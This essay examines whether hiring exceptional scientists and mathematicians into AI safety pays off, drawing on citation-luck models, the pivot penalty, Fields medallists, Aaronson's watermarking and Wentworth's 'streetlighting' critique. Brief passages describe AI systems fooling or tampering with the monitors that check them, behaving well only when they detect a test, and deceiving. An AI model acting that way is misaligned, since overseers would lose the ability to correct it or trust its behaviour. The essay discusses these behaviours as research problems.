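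One study of scientists' careers found that a scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any other paper in the sequence. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, while John Fenn published his prizewinning work late in life, after Yale had forced him to retire. Most of the physicists in the study published their most-cited paper in the first 20 years of their career. But the timing looked the same when the researchers randomly shuffled the citation counts among each person's papers, so changes in how many papers people published were enough to explain the pattern.

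This "random-impact rule" suggests that a researcher who keeps working keeps having chances at a major success. It does not mean that everyone's chances are equal. Sinatra and colleagues tested a model in which every paper by every scientist drew its impact from the same pool, and it failed because some people published highly cited papers again and again. They therefore gave each scientist $i$ a stable personal factor, $Q_i$, and multiplied it by a random factor, $p$, drawn afresh for each paper:

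$$\text{citations after ten years} = Q_i \times p$$

To estimate $Q_i$ for someone with many papers, they took the average of the logarithms of the person's citation counts, subtracted the average logarithm of $p$ (0.92 in this sample), and converted the result back from a logarithm:

$$Q_i = e^{\langle \log c_{10,i} \rangle - 0.92}$$

Using logarithms keeps one famous paper from dominating the estimate, so a high Q requires many well-cited papers. A physicist with 20 papers that each received 10 citations has a Q of about 4. If one of those papers had received 1,000 citations instead, the average number of citations per paper would rise from 10 to about 60, but Q would rise only to about 5.

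Luck varied much more than Q. The variance of the logarithm was 0.93 for $p$ and 0.21 for $Q$, so luck accounted for about 82% of the differences in impact between individual papers. Yet Q made a large difference over a career. By these figures, a physicist with an average Q has about a 0.5% chance that any given paper will be in the top 1% for citations, while one with a Q two standard deviations above average has about a 5% chance. Over 20 papers, the chance of at least one such success is about 10% for the average physicist and 66% for the one with the higher Q.

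Given these numbers, Colbourn's short fellowships seem like a poor test of potential. Even a fellow with a very high Q would probably have no major success after a year in which they wrote one paper. More time would give the same person more chances and a funder better evidence. Sinatra and colleagues found that the error in estimating Q fell below 10% after 20 papers.

How much of the variation in impact is due to luck depends on who is in the sample. *Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2019) applied the model to 28 creative fields, including film, music, books and 14 branches of science. Luck accounted for 52% of the variance in the logarithm of impact in theoretical computer science and 56% in astronomy. The figure for the physicists may be higher partly because of range restriction, since they had all survived 20 years of academic selection. The opposite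 error is a risk in very short careers, where a few lucky papers can look like a high Q.

### Disputes about timing

Later research complicated the idea that each scientist has one fixed level and that good papers arrive at random. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers*, examined 20,040 scientists and confirmed that the single most-cited paper could come at any point. But a scientist's two most-cited papers were 1.57 times as likely to be back to back as chance would predict. About 90% of the scientists had at least one "hot streak", typically lasting about four years, in which their papers had unusually high impact. Scientists did not publish more during a streak.

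The streaks began at random points, which explains why the best paper seems randomly timed. If Liu and colleagues are right, Q is an average over better and worse periods. An employer may therefore be disappointed by someone hired during a streak, or may reject someone whose streak is still to come.

The result also depends on how a scientist's best work is defined. *Quantifying the dynamics of peak innovation in scientific careers* (2023) rated papers by computer scientists and physicists with a "disruption score", which is high when later papers cite a paper instead of the older work it drew on. By that measure, their most innovative papers came earlier than chance would predict. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) found that the random-impact rule held in several comparison groups but failed among academics whose careers were lined up by the year they received tenure. A change in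 job security may affect the timing of good work in a way that is hidden when careers at different stages are pooled.

Looking outside science, Ibrahim and Zaki studied software developers and measured the impact of open-source packages by how many other packages came to depend on them. The timing of a developer's biggest success was again close to random, with a slight lean towards early work. Some developers reliably had more impact than others, but in the main analysis this lasting difference explained only about a fifth of the tendency for one success to follow another, and fading momentum explained the rest. That split is uncertain, because when they removed a period for which they had estimated the impact figures, the lasting difference explained about a third of the tendency in one half of the data and all of it in the other.

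### Why Q is not the same as ability

Sinatra and colleagues describe Q as a scientist's ability to turn a project into a high-impact paper, but they acknowledge that its source is unknown. A better education, a famous employer or a large field might raise Q, and the model's equations would be the same in each case. Ibrahim and Zaki prefer to call the corresponding factor in their data "positional advantage", because it combines skill with visibility and a developer's place in the network of projects.

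Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, showed that differences resembling Q can appear without any differences in talent. He simulated 1,000 scientists with 25 papers each. The simulated scientists mostly copied citations from earlier papers, and were more likely to copy a citation to someone who was already highly cited. In more than half of the runs, at least one scientist wrote three or more of the 25 most-cited papers. If those papers had been spread among the scientists at random, the chance would have been 0.2%. The simulation shows that a record of repeated success could come partly from reputation, though it does not prove that real scientists are equally talented.

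Citations are an especially poor guide to talent like Tao's. Simkin found only 22 of 60 Fields medallists on a list of the 100,000 most-cited scientists, and Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, was not on it. The list still partly reflected merit, since it included 27% of the winners of the Abel Prize, another top honour in mathematics, but fewer than 1% of mathematicians.

An earlier critique, *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality* (Simkin, 2020), estimated that the correlation between being among the physicists with the highest Q and winning a Nobel Prize was only 0.19. Simkin concluded that Q reflects a talent for marketing more than for good work. His figures support a milder conclusion, that physicists with a high Q were much more likely to win the prize, although most of them did not. By his reconstruction, five of the 25 physicists with the highest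 Q had won, or 20%, compared with under 1% of the whole sample. *Consistency pays off in science* (2022) compared measures of impact using the careers of Nobel laureates, and also found that the best measures gave more weight to a steady stream of good work than to rare hits.

If Q does partly reflect skill, it may be a product of several skills, as in Shockley's model. If reasoning ability is one of eight equal and independent factors in Q, and the variances are the same as for the physicists, the correlation between reasoning ability and the logarithm of a single paper's citations is only about 0.15. Averaging over 20 papers raises it to 0.32, because most of the luck evens out. More papers can never raise it above 0.35, because the other seven factors do not even out.

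## Moving to AI safety from another field

Most of the people on Colbourn's list became known for work outside AI safety, so if hired they would have to start again in a new subject. They would keep their general skills. A mathematician could still prove theorems, and a physicist could still reduce a messy system to a simple model. They would also keep much of their reputation, which helps a newcomer get meetings, grants and good students.

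Other advantages would not carry over. An expert in number theory knows which methods fail on which problems, sometimes only because a colleague spent a year finding out and told them. Someone new to AI safety lacks both this kind of knowledge and colleagues who could share it, so they may spend months on an idea that others have already abandoned. In Shockley's model, such a person might work on a given problem as well as ever but be worse at thinking of good problems and recognising worthwhile results. If the move halved both abilities, it would cut the person's output by three-quarters.

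Outsiders can also bring something that insiders lack. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) mentions the physicists who helped launch molecular biology and the psychologists who changed how economists understand decisions. But people forget the newcomers who achieved nothing in their new field, and finding out what usually happens requires counting them too.

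### The pivot penalty

*The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) examines 37 million papers and 1.8 million US patents to see how work fares when it is a pivot, meaning a move to a topic far from the researcher's earlier work.

To measure the distance, they counted how often an author had cited each journal in the previous three years, and how often the new paper cited each one. Call the two lists of counts $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$. Then

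$$\text{pivot size} = 1 - \frac{\mathbf{a} \cdot \mathbf{b}}{|\mathbf{a}|\,|\mathbf{b}|}$$

The result is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions as the author's earlier work, and 1 if it cites none of them. An author who used to cite journals A and B equally, and now cites B and C equally, has a pivot size of 0.5. For a paper with several authors, the researchers averaged the authors' pivot sizes. For patents, they used the technology classes of the cited patents instead of journals.

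A paper counted as a hit if it was among the 5% most cited from its field and year. In a straight-line fit, the estimated chance of a hit falls from about 9% at pivot size 0 to about 2% at pivot size 1. Few moves are that extreme. When researchers switched between the 22 broad fields, their average pivot size rose from about 0.5 to 0.7, and the chance of a hit fell by about 40%.

The same pattern appeared in 91% of patent classes. Patents further from an inventor's earlier work were less likely to be highly cited and were worth less to the companies that owned them, judging by how the share price moved on the day the patent was granted.

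Hill and colleagues found that large pivots were associated with fewer exceptional successes as well as more failures. Papers with small pivots were three to seven times as likely as those with large pivots to reach the top levels of citation, and the gap was wider at the highest levels. Nearly all preprints with the smallest pivots were formally published within five years, compared with about two-thirds of those with the largest.

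A possible reason is that influential papers tend to combine a little that is new with a lot that is familiar. Papers with large pivots made combinations that were unusual in science as a whole, but they had less of the conventional grounding that usually goes with high impact.

### Whether the move causes the penalty

Scientists may change topic because their work is already going badly, in which case the move itself might do no harm. So the researchers looked at people who had an outside reason to move. They found 13,455 retracted papers and followed scientists who had cited one of them but had not written it. After the retraction, these scientists moved further from their earlier work than similar scientists did, and fewer of their papers became hits. This is better evidence that moving does harm, although a retraction could also have hurt those who stayed by making their whole area look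 unreliable.

Larger teams and new collaborators were associated with higher impact, but the penalty appeared in large and small teams, with and without new co-authors, among younger and older researchers, and with and without a grant. COVID-19 research is a partial exception. In 2020, larger pivots were associated with publication in less influential journals in about 60% of fields for COVID-19 papers, compared with about 90% for other papers. Newcomers may suffer less when a subject is so new that nobody has a long head start. But each field had fewer COVID-19 papers, which makes the estimates noisier and would push the share towards half even if the penalty were just as large.

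The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), which reviews an earlier version of the paper, says the researchers did not explore the benefits of pivoting enough. It also suggests that the timing of rewards might explain the penalty, and questions measuring distance by journal instead of field. Hill and colleagues still find the penalty when they use fields, and when they count citations after two, five or ten years. The complaint about benefits is harder to answer with citations, because a mathematician who introduces a useful tool to a new field may help many people who never cite the paper.

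The measure also works less well for computer science. Researchers there publish mainly at conferences, and databases treat each year's conference as a new journal, so someone who has not changed topic can seem to have moved. Three small computing fields were among the few with no penalty, although the larger computing fields showed the usual penalty.

For an employer, the main limitation is the three-year window. Someone who moves to AI safety and keeps publishing there will no longer count as pivoting after about three years. The penalty therefore mostly describes the first papers after a move, and doesn't show how good the person's work will be ten years later.

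Even taken at face value, the penalty does not cancel out exceptional ability. In the earlier example, someone in the top 1% for ability had about a 13% chance of reaching the top 1% for output. Cutting that by 40% leaves about 8%, still eight times a random researcher's chance. This calculation is rough because it mixes two different measures of success, but it suggests that a funder should expect less from a brilliant newcomer without ruling one out.

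### Moving before there is a reputation to lose

Established scientists who change fields leave behind expertise, contacts and a reputation. PhD applicants have much less to leave behind, so studying them is a way to see whether changing fields is a disadvantage in itself. Xiang and colleagues studied 171,347 applications to a large public research university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant wanted to study a different subject from that of their last degree.

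Applicants who moved an average distance were slightly less likely to be admitted, even after the researchers adjusted for grades, test scores and other differences. The gap was 0.8 percentage points, compared with an overall admission rate of 15%. A grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale had about the same effect.

Those who enrolled also took longer to finish. At any given time, they were about 11% less likely to graduate than students who had stayed in their subject. But they published about as many papers and received about as many citations. They were no more likely to be among the top fifth of their year for citations, so these results don't support the hope that outsiders will produce more exceptional work either.

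Changing fields therefore seems to delay a young person's research more than it lowers its quality. Selection could explain part of this. If admissions committees held outsiders to a slightly higher standard, those admitted may have been stronger in ways that grades and test scores don't measure, and that strength could have hidden a drop in research quality from changing fields.

A letter of recommendation from someone who had published in the new field seemed to remove about three-quarters of the disadvantage in admissions. This could have been chance on the researchers' main measure of distance, though it was statistically significant on two others. If the effect is real, a student who wants to move could benefit from first doing a small project with someone in the field, both to get the letter and to learn what others have tried.

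### Mathematicians after the Fields Medal

*Prizes and Productivity* (Borjas and Doran, 2013) provides the closest evidence about the people Colbourn most wanted to hire, who are neither students nor average scientists. It compares 47 Fields Medal winners with 43 mathematicians who had not won the medal but had won other major prizes and whose early work was widely cited.

The comparison is fairly good because luck plays a large part in who wins the Fields Medal. It goes to at most four mathematicians every four years, all of whom must be under 40 at the start of the award year. Oded Schramm, whose work helped a younger collaborator win in 2006, missed the 2002 cutoff by about three weeks.

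Before age 40, the medal winners and the contenders both published about 3.4 papers a year. After the medal, the winners' output fell while the contenders' barely changed. The gap was about 1.4 papers a year by one estimate and 24% by another. The winners' papers also received fewer citations on average, and the winners became less likely to write one of the most-cited papers in mathematics.

Borjas and Doran then asked whether the winners were trying new subjects. The American Mathematical Society sorts papers into 73 fields, some of them outside pure mathematics. The researchers counted a field as familiar if it was one of the two in which a person had published most in their early career, or one of the 15 most closely related to either. Before the medal year, both groups published in unfamiliar fields about 5% of the time. Afterwards, the contenders did so 10% of the time and the winners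 25%.

A paper in an unfamiliar field took about 0.2 years longer to produce, or roughly ten weeks. The researchers used this to estimate how much of the winners' decline was due to exploring:

- The medal raised the chance that a paper was in an unfamiliar field by about 15 percentage points. At four papers a year, that is 0.6 extra unfamiliar papers.
- At 0.2 extra years each, those papers use up 0.12 years of work, or 12% of the mathematician's time.
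- Output fell by 24%, so exploring accounts for about half of the decline.

The other half could be due to anything from travel and administration to more time off. Borjas and Doran point out that a medal brings job offers and invitations worth far more than the $15,000 prize, and that people who become richer often choose to work less. Colbourn's proposed advance payment of $10 million might encourage a mathematician to try alignment, but it would also make it easier for them to stop working.

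Ten extra weeks is a large delay for people who normally finish a paper every three months. The delay in moving to AI safety would probably be longer, because many of these moves were to another part of mathematics and the calculation includes only attempts that ended in a published paper. A winner who spent a year on biology and gave up would not count as having moved. Learning the new subject could take up most of one of Colbourn's three-month contracts.

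But fewer papers does not necessarily mean less valuable work. The citation figures came from a limited set of journals, mainly in mathematics, so they would miss much of a paper's influence on biologists or economists. Three of the winners, René Thom, David Mumford and Stephen Smale, later did famous work in distant applied subjects, and none of the contenders did anything comparable. While Smale was laying the mathematical foundations of chaos theory, he told a young physicist that he was studying oscillators, such as pendulums and springs, and the physicist thought it absurd for a great mathematician to work on something so elementary. Smale's reputation let him look foolish for a while without much risk, an advantage that few newcomers to AI safety have.

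### Scott Aaronson and watermarking

Aaronson had spent about 25 years studying what quantum computers can and cannot do when OpenAI recruited him to work on alignment in 2022. He took two years' leave from the University of Texas at Austin. His *Theory and AI Alignment* describes his best-known result at OpenAI, a way to mark text from a language model so that someone with a secret key can later recognise it. He developed it soon after he arrived, before the release of ChatGPT.

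A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Aaronson's scheme makes the pick in a way that only looks random:

1. The software combines the secret key with the last few tokens and uses them to calculate a number $r_i$ between 0 and 1 for each possible next token $i$. These numbers look random to anyone without the key.
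2. If the model gives token $i$ a probability of $p_i$, the software chooses the token with the largest value of $r_i^{1/p_i}$.
3. To check a text later, someone with the key calculates the value of $r$ for each token in it and sees whether the values are suspiciously high.

Suppose the next word is "river" with probability 0.7 or "stream" with probability 0.3. If their values of $r$ are 0.6 and 0.9, the scores are $0.6^{1/0.7} \approx 0.48$ and $0.9^{1/0.3} \approx 0.70$, so the software writes "stream". If the values are 0.8 and 0.5, the scores are about 0.73 and 0.10, so it writes "river". Over all possible values of $r$, it writes "river" exactly 70% of the time. This is because $-\ln(r_i)/p_i$ behaves like the waiting time for a random event that happens at rate $p_i$. The word with the largest score is the one whose event happens first, and the chance that event $i$ happens first is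 $p_i$.

The watermark does not make the writing worse, because every word is still as likely as it would be without the watermark. Aaronson says people found this the most counterintuitive part.

In text without a watermark, the values of $r$ average about 0.5. In watermarked text they are higher, because the software favoured tokens with high values. If every token were a choice between two equally likely options, the average would be about 0.67. Over 100 tokens, that is nearly six standard deviations above the average expected by chance, so a false alarm would be extremely unlikely. But if the model is certain of the next token, the software has no choice to make, so the token provides no evidence of a watermark. A student can also remove the watermark by asking for an essay in French and machine-translating it.

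OpenAI never used the scheme. In May 2024, near the end of his leave, Aaronson wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that he planned to spend his remaining months helping to get watermarking deployed, and that interest in it had risen inside the company. By then the two people who had recruited him had resigned, and OpenAI was splitting up their team. He later said the company had worried, among other things, that customers would dislike watermarking and switch to a competitor. Google DeepMind did put a watermark into its Gemini models, as part of a system called SynthID. Aaronson says it is extremely similar to his own, but that Google has let few people use the detector, so it is not much help to teachers.

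Whether this move succeeded depends on what one counts. Aaronson solved a real problem within months of arriving, and other theorists, including Sam Gunn, Miranda Christ and Or Zamir, have since taken the idea much further. But his employer did not use it, and some of his colleagues in alignment tell him that they want to stop a superintelligence from killing everyone, not students from cheating. He replies that watermarking raises the more general question of whether developers can mark an AI system so that people can always recognise its output.

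### What theory has not yet given him

Watermarking suited Aaronson because he could state precisely what he wanted and already knew the tools for it. OpenAI had been most excited about a different line of work, based on proofs that a weak but honest checker can question a far more powerful, untrustworthy machine and catch it if it lies about certain mathematical claims. OpenAI's alignment team hoped that such theorems might help people get the truth out of a very capable AI system. But the theorems apply only to claims already written in mathematical form. Nobody knows how to formalize the claim that an AI system will be nice and do what people want, and Aaronson suggests that doing so is about 90% of the problem.

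He has had more success with a question from Paul Christiano of ARC about whether a neural network with some unlikely property must have it for a reason that people could find. Christiano asked how hard it is, when one can see all the weights, to tell a network with completely random weights from one that never produces a particular kind of bad output on any input. Christiano conjectured that there is always a short piece of evidence that a network is of the safe kind.

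Aaronson and an undergraduate, John Dunbar, have worked out which networks the question makes sense for, though they have not settled it. Some random networks give nearly the same output for every input, which makes the two cases either impossible or trivial to distinguish. Aaronson and Dunbar proved that a random network that is wide enough for its depth avoids this problem only if the function each unit applies to its input averages to zero over a bell curve. ReLU, the most common choice, does not meet this condition, but subtracting a suitable constant from it fixes that.

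In a talk to British government researchers in October 2025, after more than three years on the subject, Aaronson said he wanted to know what theorists like him could contribute. "I still don't feel like I have any systematic answer to that question," he said. He described most of the field's progress as trial and error, and feared that methods found that way would fail against a superintelligence. He did have a collection of separate problems on which theory had helped or might help. He was using a three-year grant to recruit students, and he asked the audience for problems to give them.

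This only partly matches Yudkowsky's prediction, since by 2025 Aaronson could clearly describe several of the real difficulties. But he lacked a way to turn them into statements that anyone could prove. In a comment on the 2024 post, Aaronson wrote that problems that require formalising an idea are common, while already formalised problems that need only a proof are much rarer. If he is right, recruiting more people like him would help less than Colbourn hoped until someone supplies more formalised problems.

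### Jacob Tsimerman's institute

Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, is the closest thing to a test of Colbourn's idea. He won the Fields Medal in July 2026, and by the end of the month had announced he was joining OpenAI to work on safety. He called AI safety the most important issue of our time and said the best place to work on it was inside a machine learning lab (Nichols, 2026, *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*).

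He had worried about AI for about a decade, and in 2025 he co-wrote a paper on ways it could kill all or nearly all of humanity, so nobody had to persuade him with an enormous fellowship. His existing interest makes him a better candidate than most of the people Colbourn wanted to invite, but it also means we will learn little from his results about what a less interested medallist would do for money.

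In September he announced that he had co-founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) and would be its scientific director. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* that the institute aims to develop "precise, robust, and reusable methods" for measuring the risks of AI. It is independent of any company and will be based in the San Francisco Bay Area, near many of the leading labs and safety organisations.

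In Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, Tsimerman argues for involving mathematicians. He thinks that nobody yet has the right ideas for making a superintelligence safe, and that mathematicians are used to working on problems whose answers they do not know. He particularly wants to understand how to tell from the numbers inside a neural network what it has learned and how it makes decisions. ARC's work on random networks is an early attempt at a similar problem.

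Tsimerman's plans for MAISI also address some of what newcomers lose by changing fields. It will run seminars, working groups and guest lectures, much like a university mathematics department, and will teach people the existing theories before they try to extend them. It will also work with other safety organisations. Where necessary, it will publish lecture notes and blog posts without waiting for peer review, because Tsimerman considers the work a race against the growing abilities of AI. He says he would be thrilled if somebody else solved the problem first.

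Publishing a proof without review carries little risk because other mathematicians can check it, but they cannot so easily check whether the theorem matters for safety. Aaronson's experience suggests that judging this may be harder than proving the theorem, and a group of excellent mathematicians will not necessarily judge it better than one would.

The institute's first full research semester begins in January 2027, so it is too early to judge the move by its results. Since the launch, Tsimerman has argued to a wider audience that mathematics is critical to a precise and rigorous understanding of a technology's foundations (*We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, *Time*, 30 November 2026). If he follows the pattern of earlier medallists, he will publish fewer papers than he would have in pure mathematics. That would be weak evidence of whether the move was a good idea,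 especially if his institute puts its best work in lecture notes.

### Physicists and Olympiad medallists

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks that many researchers drift towards easy work because they cannot see how to begin on the hard problems. He has proposed looking for people at roughly the level of a physics postdoc, who he thinks can see how to begin. If he is right, the field does not need to compete for Fields medallists. Universities train far more physicists to postdoctoral level than they can offer permanent jobs, and many would move for an ordinary salary.

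Seeing how to approach a problem doesn't guarantee progress, though. Aaronson has seen several possible approaches. A physicist may also find an approach to a problem that resembles the hard one but leaves out what makes it hard, and it could take years for anyone to notice.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who has worked to bring people into AI safety in France, replied to Wentworth that he had recruited Olympiad medallists and students from the country's most selective schools, and he saw this as a reason to doubt that recruiting more exceptional people would be enough. His experience is useful because he tried what most people only argue about. But his recruits were students who had shown that they could solve difficult set problems and had not yet had years of practice at research, so Wentworth could be right about physicists even if all the medallists disappointed.

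Finding out whether a student was a good choice also takes a long time. If the random-impact rule holds in AI safety, most recruits judged after two or three years will not yet have done their best work.

Small numbers make it harder to learn how often gifted recruits produce major work. If a recruiter brings in 20 brilliant students and each has a 5% chance of producing major work, there is about a 36% chance that none of them will. If each has only a 1% chance, that figure rises to about 82%. A recruiter who first thought the two rates equally likely, and then saw no major work, should put about 70% on the lower one. That is a modest change from 50% after years of work, and it assumes that the recruiter would recognise major work on seeing it.

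People in AI safety often disagree about whether recruiting someone to the field was a success. Suppose a former medallist joins an AI company and writes a well-cited paper on how to interpret a language model. The company would probably call the recruitment a success. Someone who thinks such work avoids the hard problems might call it a failure, or even a loss if the medallist would otherwise have tried something harder.

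The famous cases also don't show what share of able newcomers succeed. Journalists wrote about Tsimerman's move because he had just won a Fields Medal, and Aaronson describes his own progress on a widely read blog. A little-known physicist who spent two years on alignment, found nothing and went back to physics would probably leave no public record, so nobody knows how many such people there are.

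## How the research direction limits what ability can achieve

Two equally able newcomers to AI safety can get very different results because they join different research directions. A research direction is a broad line of work with its own assumptions about what would make AI safe. Interpretability researchers, for example, assume they can learn enough from the numbers inside a neural network to notice danger. Agent foundations researchers assume the field first needs a mathematical theory of how any goal-directed system reasons. If a direction's central assumption is wrong, excellent work within it may do little for safety.

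A commenter on a 2024 strategy update from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives the example of late nineteenth-century physicists, who spent decades looking for the ether, the substance they thought carried light. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity, but neither gave up the old notions of space and time, even after Einstein had published the theory. Lack of talent can hardly explain this. Physicists could also eventually settle the question by experiment, which AI safety researchers often cannot do.

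### What researchers can check

Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, or write it in a language that a computer can check. Some experimental work on AI safety also has a tight feedback loop. In August 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published a study of ten alignment failures, including deception, for which they had numerical tests. They scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. If a model behaves honestly in 60% of test cases and a method raises that to 90%, it has closed three-quarters of the gap. They also checked that the best method against deception still worked in longer conversations and on a model 4.5 times as large.

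Nobody can check in this way that a method will keep a far more capable AI system safe, because that system does not exist yet. Once it does, Yudkowsky's worry about fatal mistakes would apply to any test of it. A model that can detect a test may also behave well only during it.

Researchers therefore have to extrapolate. Suppose a method has worked on ten generations of models in a row. If we started with no idea how often such methods work, Laplace's rule of succession gives an 11/12 chance, or about 92%, that it will work on the next generation. That is already too low for a system that could kill large numbers of people, and the formula assumes that the next model resembles the earlier ones. Much of the disagreement between researchers pursuing different directions is about that assumption.

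A newcomer can see which directions have publications, jobs and confident mentors, but these mostly show success by a direction's own standards. Understanding the reasoning behind a direction can take a long time. David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and volunteered to write public explanations of its plans. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025), he says he kept putting off the writing because he could never describe the plans in a way that satisfied Christiano and Mark Xu, the two people at ARC who understood them best. Colbourn's fellows would have had only a two-week retreat to compare the whole field.

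*An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* argues that independent alignment researchers need to be exceptionally good at philosophy of science because the field hasn't settled on its basic concepts and methods. A person can win an Olympiad medal or even a Fields Medal without having to show that skill.

### Wentworth's selection model

Wentworth thinks most of the field has drifted towards the wrong work, and would do so even if everyone were honest and hard-working. *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) compares safety researchers to the drunk in an old joke who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there. Wentworth calls this "streetlighting".

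He begins with two imaginary newcomers, Alice and Bob, who have similar training. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when it could fool the people and sensors that monitor it. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she can't make progress on it, and moves to technical governance. If she had stayed, she might have burned out, or funders might have noticed that she had no results and stopped paying her.

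Bob spends the same few months on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue with each other and a person judges. He produces some small but tangible results and feels that he is making progress, so he carries on and keeps his funding. Funders reward his progress because it is easier to see than whether his work makes humanity more likely to survive.

This effect could be strong. In a hypothetical example, 100 equally able newcomers split evenly between a hard direction and an easy one. Each year, 80% of those in the hard direction leave, compared with 20% in the easy one. After two years, 2 people remain in the hard direction and 32 in the easy one, so about 94% of those remaining are in the easy one. Greater ability might even shorten a person's stay in the hard direction, because a quicker researcher would notice sooner that they were stuck.

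This calculation does not depend on which direction is more useful, and Wentworth accepts that, under his model, the easy work could be the right work. The model therefore explains how a field could go wrong without anyone noticing, but it is not evidence that AI safety has gone wrong. Wentworth assumes that it has and refers readers to other essays for the arguments.

Wentworth thinks that AI companies select theories in a similar way. In his hypothetical example, a chief executive wants to win the race to build general AI but also needs a safety strategy. One adviser, named Eliezer after Yudkowsky, believes that alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. Another, named Paul after Christiano, holds views that could be loosely interpreted to justify racing. The executive adopts Paul's position, and the version that spreads through the company supports racing even more than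 the original. A gifted person who joins such a company may find that somebody else has already chosen the research direction, for reasons unrelated to whether it will work.

### Turning away from hard problems

Wentworth doubts that selection explains everything, because he also sees individual newcomers move towards easier work. His third character, Carol, is studying the same problem as Alice when she realises that an AI system could tamper with the sensors that people use to check on it. In extreme cases, nobody could detect the tampering, so nobody could learn from mistakes or train the system to behave better. Carol wonders whether a solution could work without accurate sensors, but she sees nowhere to start and returns to something easier within seconds.

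In Wentworth's account, Carol chooses an easier problem first and justifies it afterwards. She may add a simplifying assumption and claim that the problem would be impossible without it. She may say that the easier version is still useful progress, or that it will help to align near-term AI systems, which can then solve the harder problem. Most often, he thinks, she doesn't ask whether her work brings anyone closer to aligning a superintelligence, because the people around her treat it as useful. He adds that participants in a workshop where they had to solve levels of a puzzle game on their first attempt also tended to invent simplifying assumptions.

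This part of the argument is harder to assess. Simplifying a problem is a normal and often successful way to begin research, as in ARC's work on random networks. If every defence of an easier problem counts as a rationalisation, no researcher could show that Wentworth had misjudged them. Observers' reports also differ widely. One person who had met between 100 and 200 people in AI safety said the great majority were doing comfortable, tractable work. Another, who knew people at several leading safety organisations, thought that about 90% of the researchers they knew were doing work that looked good for solving the main problem.

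### Objections to Wentworth's account

One later reviewer of Wentworth's post argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation. Suppose that solving a hard problem is worth 100 times as much as solving an easier one, but a researcher has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving the hard problem and a one-in-five chance of solving the easier one. If solving the easier problem is worth 1 unit, the expected value is 0.1 for the hard problem and 0.2 for the easier one, so the researcher should choose the easier problem. But if solving the easier problem would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe, even certain success is worth nothing. Wentworth and his critics disagree mainly about how often easier problems are of this kind.

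Leo Gao, another AI researcher, replied that most work in any field is weak, often predictably so, and that a few people make progress anyway. Gao compared safety research with work on making AI more capable. Many language specialists once dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matchers that brought nobody closer to real understanding. Gao also guessed that at least 90% of the papers at a leading machine learning conference contribute nothing to general AI, yet the field has advanced alarmingly fast.

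Wentworth answered that his complaint was about which work becomes popular, since weak work can do little harm if people ignore it. Gao replied that popularity had been a poor guide in capabilities research too. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and almost nobody noticed an important paper on how models improve with size when it came out. The two partly agreed about interpretability. Wentworth said it might be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have. But he thought several other directions Gao considered promising were almost useless for aligning a system much smarter than people.

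Wentworth may also be wrong about who enters the field. He blames university clubs for recruiting ordinary science and engineering undergraduates, who he thinks lack the skill to see how to approach the hard problems. But undergraduates were only about 20% of the participants in roughly four MATS programmes before he wrote, and about half of the people MATS accepted were working professionals. Student groups ranked sixth among its sources of applicants. According to the older *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns*, about 10% of participants were postdocs.

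These figures weaken his explanation of how the field got to where it is, though MATS is only one route into the field. They don't affect the selection model, which works just as well if everyone is brilliant. They also don't show whether physicists would do better, which his recruitment proposal assumes. Even people at the theory conference he praised for its work on hard problems disagreed about his criticism of the rest of the field.

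Another reviewer found the selection model and the account of turning away insightful, but thought Wentworth was wrong to treat alignment as a field that exists to solve one big problem. The reviewer thought people with good research taste can also do great work by following their curiosity towards a deeper scientific understanding of AI. If so, a result that seems to avoid the hard problem today could matter later, though someone working in a dead end could make the same claim about their own results.

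### MIRI's mathematical programme

Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, the opposite of its present aim. They assumed that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Yudkowsky came to think that assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. His ability had presumably changed little in three years, but by his later standards the first direction would have made the danger from AI arrive sooner.

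From 2013 MIRI concentrated on agent foundations. Its researchers wanted a theory that covered real AI systems, which have limited time to calculate and are part of the world they reason about. Standard theories of rational choice describe an agent that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs and acts on the world from outside.

Their best-known result is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016. The algorithm assigns probabilities to statements that are already true or false but that nobody has had time to work out, such as the claim that a particular very distant digit of π is a 7. It does this the way a betting market sets prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and its price is the statement's probability. The prices are good enough if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy and a limited amount to lose can make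 an unlimited profit.

Suppose a market charges 30 cents for a share in the claim that a distant digit is a 7, and does the same for an endless series of other digits, all too distant for any trader to calculate in time. If about one in ten of these digits is a 7, a trader who sells one share in each claim receives 30 cents per share and pays out an average of 10 cents. The trader's profits would grow without limit, so good prices must eventually settle near 10 cents. Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that an algorithm can find prices that prevent all such strategies from making unlimited profits.

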